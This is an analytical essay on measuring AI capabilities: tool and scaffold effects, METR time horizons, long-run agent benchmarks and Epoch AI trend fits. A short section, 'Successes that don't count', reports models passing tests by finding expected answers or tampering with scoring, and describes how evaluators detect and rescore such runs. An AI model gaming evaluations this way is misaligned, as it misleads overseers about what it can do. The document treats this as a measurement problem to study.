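The two ARC harnesses differed in memory, not in access to search or code. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, is better for testing the effect of those tools because a model can attempt the questions with or without them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on the benchmark, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% with reasoning alone and 64.7% with tools, which included web search and running code. The tools cut the number of wrong answers by about 18%.

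Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs that the model had found an answer online. It scored confirmed cases as wrong, so leaked answers probably don't explain much of the gain.

A larger token budget might explain the 7.9-point gain. The run with tools also had compaction and could use up to 3 million tokens. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, extra tokens alone raised scores on this benchmark by about as much, although with other models and more lenient scoring. Attributing the whole gain to search and code would require a run that holds the token budget fixed.

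Large differences between models also remain when they have access to tools. The software company Vellum lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%, although Astra had just solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3.

These comparisons are informative only if the task is possible without tools, and the gravitational-wave task wasn't. For such work, comparing two models that both have tools is more useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the largest gains over the previous models in scientific and engineering work on the command line, computer use, and long agentic and professional tasks. If the scaffolds stayed the same, those gains came from the models using the same tools better.

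### Elaborate scaffolds against simple ones

Companies put a lot of work into their coding scaffolds, so METR checked whether its own plainer ones were limiting models' performance. METR usually measures time horizons with ReAct, the basic agent loop, or Triframe, which adds sub-agents before every action. One sub-agent suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals to choose which action to take. Claude Code and Codex have much longer instructions, including advice to keep to-do lists, and their makers tuned them for their own models.

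The commercial scaffolds did no better. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data to see how easily chance could reverse the order. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, nearly an even split. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

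This null result applies only to the extra features of commercial scaffolds. METR's simple scaffolds also gave the model tools and a loop, so the comparison didn't test whether those matter. The conditions may also have favoured METR's scaffolds. People usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work, but METR's tasks run with nobody present, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help when there was no user to reply. METR also thinks its adapted versions of the two scaffolds were still rough, and that the GPT-5-Codex model might have used Codex better than GPT-5 did.

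ARC Prize (2026) gives a smaller example from its ARC-AGI-3 competition. One of the three teams that won the first milestone prize had built extra software around an open-weight model, but the team's top-scoring run had all of that software switched off.

These results are consistent with the large effect in ARC-AGI-3. An agent badly needs access to its earlier reasoning, but a to-do list adds little if the model already keeps track of its work.

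### Bad plans and bad execution

An agent that fails at a long job may have chosen the wrong steps or carried out the right ones badly. To tell which, researchers can supply the plan, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals, so any failures must come from execution. They can also compare the agent's own plan with a known solution, which is easy in a game.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* took the second approach with 160 runs by two models that scored below 1%. The researchers wrote a strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand. Most often, the models identified what an action did but failed to find the rule that made it useful. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never combined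 the two actions by rotating the container before pouring.

Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it vigorously. In another game, it finished the first level in 37 actions on the theory that clicking teleported its character, which happened to work there. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistake about the game, though it carried out its plan well enough. GPT-5.5 more often described the right idea but failed to commit to it, drifting into comparisons with Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

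OpenAI's later discovery about the harness makes that diagnosis less certain. A model that loses its reasoning after every move is likely to reopen questions it had already settled, so this loss may explain some of GPT-5.5's indecision. The researchers also had to study GPT-5.5 in a special mode that drew out its explanations, because it returned no reasoning in the normal test.

Astra's success gives some evidence that working out the rules of these games was a bigger obstacle than carrying out the moves. With its reasoning retained, and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win. However, the games are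 small and completely predictable, and real projects leave much more room for execution to go wrong.

An agent can also stick to a plan for too long. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at step 4 that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR wonders whether the model has a strong tendency to tick items off a list and avoid unticking them. If so, a to-do list could make the agent worse at revising its plan.

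ByteDance's researchers tested a different planning aid, called goal mode, on 14 *EdgeBench* tasks. In goal mode, the agent sets a goal at the start, keeps it active throughout, and marks it complete only after validating the work. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 42.6 to 43.1, and the older GPT-5.4's rose from 26.1 to 31.8. About four-fifths of GPT-5.4's gain came from two tasks, and its score fell by at least a point on five others, so the results are weak evidence that goal mode helps in general.

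### What happens as a run goes on

The full benchmark tests what agents can do with more time. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games, and would take an estimated 57.2 hours of human expert work on average and 320 at most. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests any number of times, and it can submit work to a judging program that uses hidden tests and returns scores or comments. The researchers also score the work at fixed intervals without telling the agent.

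Five models made three attempts at each task. The table gives the average of their best scores so far, out of 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

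Opus 4.8 had three-quarters of its final score after two hours, and the last four hours added only 1.5 points. More time could make up for a weaker model, but GPT-5.4 needed 12 hours to reach the score Opus 4.8 had after two. Many tasks give partial credit, so Opus's score of 51.3 doesn't mean that it finished half of them.

Opus's 2.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 in the main results is also less secure because Opus had a context window of a million tokens, while Codex summarised GPT-5.5's text at 256,000. In a separate test on 42 tasks, cutting Opus's window to 200,000 tokens lowered its 12-hour score by 4.4 points, which is more than that lead.

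Averaged over all the tasks, the scores closely follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

*S*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + (*h* / *t*)ᵇ)

*C* is the ceiling that the score approaches, *h* is the time it takes to get halfway there, and *b* sets how steeply the score rises. With a ceiling of 60, a halfway time of one hour and *b* = 1, an agent would score 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 53 after eight.

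ByteDance's researchers explain the curve by treating each task as a network of parts, where finishing one part helps with its neighbours. Progress needs both finished parts to build on and unfinished parts to work on, so its rate is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share finished. They measure that rate against the logarithm of time because they assume each step up in difficulty multiplies the number of things to try.

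The close fit doesn't establish this explanation. A best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging 134 tasks smooths out the jumps, so several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. All four S-shaped formulas the researchers compared had typical errors between 0.39 and 0.40 points. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest with a typical error below one point, but this was a fairly easy test because Opus gained only about 3 points after the sixth hour. Single tasks often look nothing like the average, and some have long plateaus followed by sudden breakthroughs.

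Scores could also rise because a longer run allows more attempts. To test this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six fresh two-hour runs with only the best result kept. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. The agent therefore gained something from its earlier work beyond the benefit of more attempts.

The fresh runs lost their files as well as their text. Keeping the files may preserve much of the benefit. In another test, the scaffold repeatedly restarted GPT-5.5 without its earlier text but kept its files, including a progress file that it could read and update. On the same 14 tasks as the goal-mode test, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with these restarts and 42.6 in a normal run.

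Newer models improve faster during a run. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which models started at about the same score, around 7 out of 100, and measured how much they gained over two hours. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the researchers estimate that it doubles roughly every three months. Newer models didn't always submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions beat their previous best. Equal starting scores only partly separate learning from prior knowledge, though, because a model may already know a method but use it only after feedback shows that the task needs it.

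The judge makes all of this easier than most real work, because it gives the agent an authoritative score again and again, for hours.

### What models take over from scaffolds

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) examined tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and other techniques that improve a model after its main training. It used published results, not new experiments, to estimate how much more training compute would have produced the same gain as each technique. If adding a web browser helps as much as training with five times the compute, for example, its "compute-equivalent gain" is 5. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some were above 20. These figures applied only to particular benchmarks.

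Companies have since moved some of these techniques into training. Reasoning models write a chain of thought without a special prompt. OpenAI also trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, and with a summary replacing the conversation when it gets too long. This makes the 2023 calculation harder to repeat, because removing the scaffold now puts the model in conditions its training didn't prepare it for, so it no longer leaves an ordinary model to compare against.

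Scaffolds might only help a model that is already able to use them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores partly test this. With its memory restored, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, far below the 62.7% that Astra scored on the other games without that help. The real gap is probably wider, because the public games seem to be easier. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the others. The memory features couldn't make up for the weaker model, but Astra at maximum effort also lost more than a third of its score without them, so its near-perfect result needed both a strong model and the memory features.

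Stronger models don't always gain more from a scaffold. Goal mode improved GPT-5.4 more than GPT-5.5, perhaps because it added a behavior that the newer model already had.

Another objection is that any scaffold's advantage is temporary. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize expects the best ideas from scaffolds to end up inside the models, as chain-of-thought prompting did. Something similar seems to have happened with the hand-made scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code in a separate test, the model built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat, one for predicting the patrols, and one that checked its predictions against the game. Six months earlier, Opus 4.6 had relied on people to build that kind of game-specific help, which didn't work in an unfamiliar game.

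## Measuring the length of task a model can finish

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly full marks in six months. Tests often become too easy for new models in this way, and scores on a harder replacement can't be plotted as a continuation of the old ones. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR addressed this by taking tasks from several tests, ranging from trivial to very hard, and ranking them all by how long they take a person. A model's time horizon is its position on that scale.

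### From human times to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original suite, the easiest were 66 single steps that take a developer 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest included research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper, gives the example of speeding up a Python program by moving work to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. A computer can score every task.

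METR then works out a model's horizon as follows:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is two hours.
2. It runs the model six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. That makes around a thousand runs in all.
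3. Reviewers check for runs that got the right result by cheating, and rescore them.
4. It fits a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates, using the logarithm of human time. On this scale, going from 10 to 20 minutes is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 hours.
5. It finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. Setting *t* equal to *h* gives a chance of one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, *b*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

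For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original result for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The curve passes through both points if (25/137)ᵇ = 0.25, so *b* is about 0.8. That curve predicts that GPT-5 will finish 66% of one-hour tasks, 39% of four-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

Extending the curve in the other direction gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

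To compute the confidence interval, METR draws random samples of its task families, tasks and runs, and refits the curve to each sample. A wide interval means that a different selection of tasks could easily have given a different horizon.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 revision, and Lee gives the value for Opus 4.6. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers that suite unreliable above 16 hours, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

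| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
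| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | Upper end beyond the suite's reliable range |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, so its current values for the older models differ slightly from these. In April, Lee gave a figure of about three hours for GPT-5.

Noise can't explain the growth over the whole period, because the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval is more than 40 times the top of GPT-4's. It's much harder to say how far Opus 4.6 is ahead of Opus 4.5, because their intervals overlap by hours. The difference is somewhat less uncertain than the overlap suggests, since the two models attempted largely the same tasks and an unlucky choice of tasks would affect both.

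Lee explains that the upper ends are so high because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The no-reasoning horizon of GPT-6 Astra was uncertain for the same reason.

Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a new total of 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, though the model hadn't changed, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The figures in the table therefore describe the models on one suite, and mixing values from different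 suites can falsely suggest that the pace of progress changed.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR already considered the revised suite nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It released a replacement with longer tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used the new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They estimated that frontier models had horizons of about a working week, doubling about every 3.6 months.

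This roughly matches the trend on the old suite. Doubling every 3.6 months from 16 hours in April would give about 60 hours by November. A working week is somewhat less than that, but the 16-hour figure was at the edge of what METR could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member guessed early in the year that horizons on this sort of task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, which now looks a little high.

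*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also reproduces an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who started from Anthropic's internal index of model capability. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because converting an index into hours requires calibrating it against earlier time horizons, usually METR's.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with 131 days on the previous suite. The January revision had shortened the doubling time by 34 days just by changing the tasks, so the new figure doesn't establish that progress sped up. Establishing that would require a statistical test on comparable data.

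METR also included tasks that no program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

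METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier models were clearly below it. This seems inconsistent with the verdict that no design was useful, but perhaps a design can just clear METR's bar and still not be worth using. It would also help to know how many human proposals METR's staff would call useful, since most first ideas for an evaluation are probably not very good.

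METR (2026) had already used a set of conceptual arguments as one of five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Another task was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR used these tests to assess whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, which includes work with and without clear scores.

The weaker results aren't surprising, since reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks and nobody can easily check whether a research direction was a good choice. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay difficult to establish. A week-long horizon therefore applies to tasks with a checkable result, and it would be a mistake to assume that models can also complete a week of research planning.

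### Does one failure rate fit every task?

Toby Ord's proposal of a constant failure rate amounts to the *p*ⁿ formula with minutes of human work in place of steps:

*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Under the proposal, a model has an 80% chance of success when *t* is 0.32 times *h*, so its 80% horizon should always be about a third of its 50% horizon. The ratios for actual models in METR's data are lower.

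| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 23% |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at most 25% |

The first four rows use METR's original suite, so that both horizons come from the same tasks. The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

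METR reads both horizons off its S-shaped curve, but the curve's shape does not explain the gap between the measured ratios and the ratio a constant failure rate predicts. An S-shaped curve that matches a constant failure rate in height and slope at the 50% point gives a ratio of 37%, which is even further from the measured values.

Noise is a more serious worry. GPT-5's interval on the original suite started at 68 minutes, and a 50% horizon that short would put its ratio at 37%, in line with Ord's model. No single row is conclusive. All five ratios are below the one Ord's model predicts, but they share many of the same tasks, so they aren't independent tests. Opus 4.5's 9% may well be a fluke, since the ratio for the later Mythos Preview could be as high as 25%.

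For GPT-5, the two formulas disagree most about long tasks:

| Human time for the task | METR's fitted curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 h 17 min | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% | 30% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 16 hours | 17% | 0.8% |

Models fail more short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and finish more long ones. On the fitted curve, GPT-5 finishes one in six 16-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant, it would finish almost none, and a model that usually finished them would be a clearer capability jump.

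The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how well they suit the model. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model solved about a third of them in every run, about a third in none, and the rest in only some runs. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task, it would have solved about one task in 64 in all six runs and failed about one in 64 in all six. Even for the 90-minute tasks, where a constant failure rate predicts 63% success, it would have solved only 6% or 7% in every run.

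Six successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds at a task, because a model with a 90% success rate will get six out of six about half the time. But no single success rate near 50% could produce those thirds.

A mixture of tasks can produce horizons close to o3's, which are 20 minutes at 80% success and 92 minutes at 50%. Suppose a model's chance of finishing a task halves with every 10 hours of task length on half of all tasks, and with every 30 minutes on the other half. Its overall 80% horizon is then 20 minutes and its 50% horizon is 97 minutes. On tasks 97 minutes long, this model would get about a quarter right in all six runs, a quarter wrong in all six, and the rest right in only some runs. To match GPT-5's split into thirds, the halving times of the two groups would have to differ even more.

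Every failure in this example is still a random slip, but the evidence rules out a single rate of slipping for all tasks. Many of the tasks the model never solved may contain something it can't do, but six runs aren't enough to distinguish that from a very high error rate.

In the reverse hypothetical, luck plays no part, and each hour of work has the same chance of containing an obstacle that the model can never get past. Every run of a given task would then end the same way, but success across tasks would still fall at a constant rate as tasks got longer, and the 80% horizon would still be a third of the 50% horizon. Repeated runs are therefore evidence about the role of luck, and the ratio of the two horizons is evidence about whether trouble is spread evenly over working time. The hypothesis that random slips occur at a single rate fits both kinds of evidence poorly.

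This limits how much accumulated errors can explain. On tasks that GPT-5 solves in some runs, making fewer slips, repairing more of them or trying again should help. On tasks it never solves, improving the steps it already does well would probably achieve little, just as perfecting 499 easy steps did little for the task with one very hard step. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, six attempts would solve 98% of the tasks at least once. With GPT-5's actual split into thirds, six attempts solve about two-thirds.

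Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the original suite doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. These estimates suggest that Opus 4.5 could do more of the longer tasks but was about as reliable on the shorter ones, though the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

### How realistic are the tasks?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of the evidence comes from METR's own paper, which lists ways the tasks differ from real work. They are scored automatically, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgments. They don't involve working with or competing against anyone else. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake, whereas breaking a company's live website can have serious consequences.

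METR concedes most of this in its public answers. It found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. In the other fields it looked at, horizons had also grown exponentially, but from different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Data from inside AI companies also give far shorter horizons.

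I don't think Witkin's stronger conclusion follows.

A model that goes from four-minute tasks to week-long ones has changed a great deal, even if all of those tasks are tidy. But the number of hours doesn't carry over to messier work, so METR's chart can't be used to tell whether a model can take over a week of a colleague's job.

### Whose working time?

Witkin also objects to the people METR timed, calling them a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes them as professionals with about five years of relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and says its times probably overestimate what an expert would need. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions estimates that someone who knows the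 field well could be up to ten times faster, in which case a week-long task might take them half a day.

Of the 31 tasks in the January suite with a length of eight hours or more, METR had timed people successfully on only 5, and it relied on estimates for the other 26. The estimates matter most for the newest models, whose horizons depend on these long tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such problems could change the results. METR treats each human time as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. If the times are all too long or all too short, by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon is off by a factor of 2.3.

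METR averages only the times from successful attempts, so if half the testers give up on a task, its length reflects the faster half. Accounting for the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same amount shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, which the public data can't rule out. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons are growing faster than the chart shows.

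So mistakes in timing have little effect on the growth rate, though a change of tasks affects it more, as METR's January revision showed.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR has responded to saturation mainly by building longer tasks, but timing people on longer tasks is more expensive. Paying several people to spend a week on one task costs far more than paying them for an hour, and some of them will fail the task.

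In July 2026 METR tried another approach, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. This is the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement. The model is cheaper for budgets below that point, and the person is cheaper above it. The test has no pass mark, so a model can't reach a maximum score as long as further improvement is possible.

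METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR let six models each spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from a record that people had already optimised heavily. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which would take people about 24 hours of work at the estimated rate.

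The figure for human time is very uncertain, since it rests on interviews with two contributors and on estimates by an AI model, and it covers only one project. But most of that time went into ideas that didn't work, and a task suite made of problems with known solutions includes little work of that kind.

### Successes that don't count

A model can pass a test without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer or tampering with the scoring. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the score. In the January revision, METR also changed or removed some tasks because they were easy to cheat on.

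A few missed cases of cheating can change the measured horizon a lot because the curves are so flat. Suppose a model finishes 40% of eight-hour tasks without cheating, and METR fails to notice that it cheats on another 10%. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5, that raises the 50% horizon from four hours to eight. Broken tasks that no model could pass can lower the horizon just as much. If the failure rate were constant, as Ord proposed, the curve would be steeper and these errors would matter less.

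### Is a longer task a harder one?

*The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 critique, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects the premise that the time humans take to finish a task measures its difficulty. It cites a programming task that requires matching payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

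People spend some of those hours thinking hard and others reading, typing and looking things up, which a model does very quickly. METR notes that agents also often write in one go what a person builds up bit by bit. But good models still fail some tasks that take people seconds, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam.

METR does not count a collection of separate problems as one long task, which rules out the most obvious way to make a task seem longer than it is. The case for measuring length in human time is that it predicts success reasonably well, since models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. But the connection is loose. Among tasks of roughly the same length, GPT-5 always solved some and never solved others, so human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model.

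### Reach without a cause

Despite these problems, time horizons are good evidence that models can now finish tasks that earlier models rarely could. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes. Even if its success rate fell as slowly with task length as GPT-5's does, it would finish only about 5% of two-hour tasks. This makes o3, which finishes about half, a capability jump over GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would finish 36% on the same assumption, so o3's improvement over it looks more like a skill gain.

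The horizon is much less useful for identifying where an improvement came from. METR gives every model tools and lets it act in a loop, and it runs reasoning models with their reasoning on. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, while o1, which does, had one of about 40 minutes. But o1 was also trained differently, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the difference came from reasoning.

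A model's measured horizon also depends partly on the software METR uses to run the tests. When METR moved to a new system, with the same tasks and the same models, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's fell from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had a statistically significant change in their task scores. These effects are small compared with the several hundredfold growth in horizons, but they could easily account for the gap between two neighbouring releases.

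Results on individual tasks offer a better clue. If a new model mainly makes fewer mistakes, it should succeed in every run on tasks that its predecessor solved only in some runs. It should also solve some tasks that its predecessor never solved if it has gained a new ability. METR publishes its raw data, so anyone can count both kinds of change, but the counts would not show whether longer reasoning caused them.

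## Whether overall progress broke from its earlier trend

The timing of a speed-up is also evidence of its cause. If training models to reason at length gave them new capabilities, progress across many tests should have sped up soon after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. A second speed-up in 2026 would need another explanation, because the leading models could already reason at length by then.

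### Jumps, slopes and big steps

Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months. A new technique might double it immediately but leave the pace unchanged, so models would stay one doubling ahead of the old trend. Or the technique might add nothing at first but cut the doubling time to 3.5 months. Models would then be one doubling ahead after seven months, two after fourteen, and more than three after two years. On a logarithmic chart, a one-off jump shifts the trend line up without changing its slope, while a faster pace makes the line steeper. It takes several releases to tell the two apart.

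A temporary speedup in progress has a lasting effect. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, considers what happens if time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then go back to doubling every seven months. Horizons would remain about ten times as long as under the old trend.

Steps between releases can be large even on a perfectly steady trend. If horizons double every 131 days, each model from a company that releases one a year will have about seven times the horizon of the last. Models also scatter around the trend line. On the ECI, the record rose six points in the three months between o1-mini and o1, about five months of progress at the average rate since then. Both models are still within two points of the same straight line.

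### Eight curves and four measures

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted curves to older models' results and checked how well each curve predicted the results of newer models. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2.

The maths index shows what a point on such a scale means. Epoch AI assumed that a model of ability *θ* answers a question correctly with probability

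*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model with ability 0 has a 50% chance, ability 1 gives 73% and ability 2 gives 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Epoch AI then stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the ECI.

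It tried eight curves, where *t* is time and the other letters are numbers to fit:

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Broken line | A line that may bend once, where the data suggest | A new slope from some date |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
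| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ | Acceleration at a rate set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Progress that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite scores at a finite date |

A curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data it hadn't used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in its predictions for later ones. It repeated this, adding one model at a time and refitting the curves. Its main measure was the typical error over the following six months. It also dropped observations to check whether the top-ranked curve depended on one unusual model.

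More frequent releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One kept only models that set a record, and another connected those records with lines to give a value for every day. The main conclusions held in all four.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, the reasoning split predicted best overall. Reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is stronger evidence that progress sped up than it is for this particular pattern. The reasoning split also had an advantage because Epoch AI specified which models could reason, and it could not have been used to forecast the jump before the first reasoning model existed.

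WeirdML V2 was the only measure that showed no speed-up, and a single line fitted it best. The benchmark gives models five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on conditions like these. Reasoning models can still think before each submission, so if long reasoning alone were enough to speed up progress, WeirdML scores should probably have sped up too. However, the benchmark's early record is short and may hide a break.

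The split also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of the heavier reinforcement learning and extra inference compute that arrived with it. Epoch AI adds that the three measures showing faster progress focus heavily on maths and programming, where computers can check the answers and companies have worked hardest. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

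Going from 130 to 140 on the scale may not represent the same improvement as going from 140 to 150, and stretching one end of the scale could turn a straight line into an accelerating one. The time horizon is less vulnerable to this problem because it is measured in hours of human work. Both measures still depend on which tests people chose to build as models improved.

### How much was the jump, and how much the slope?

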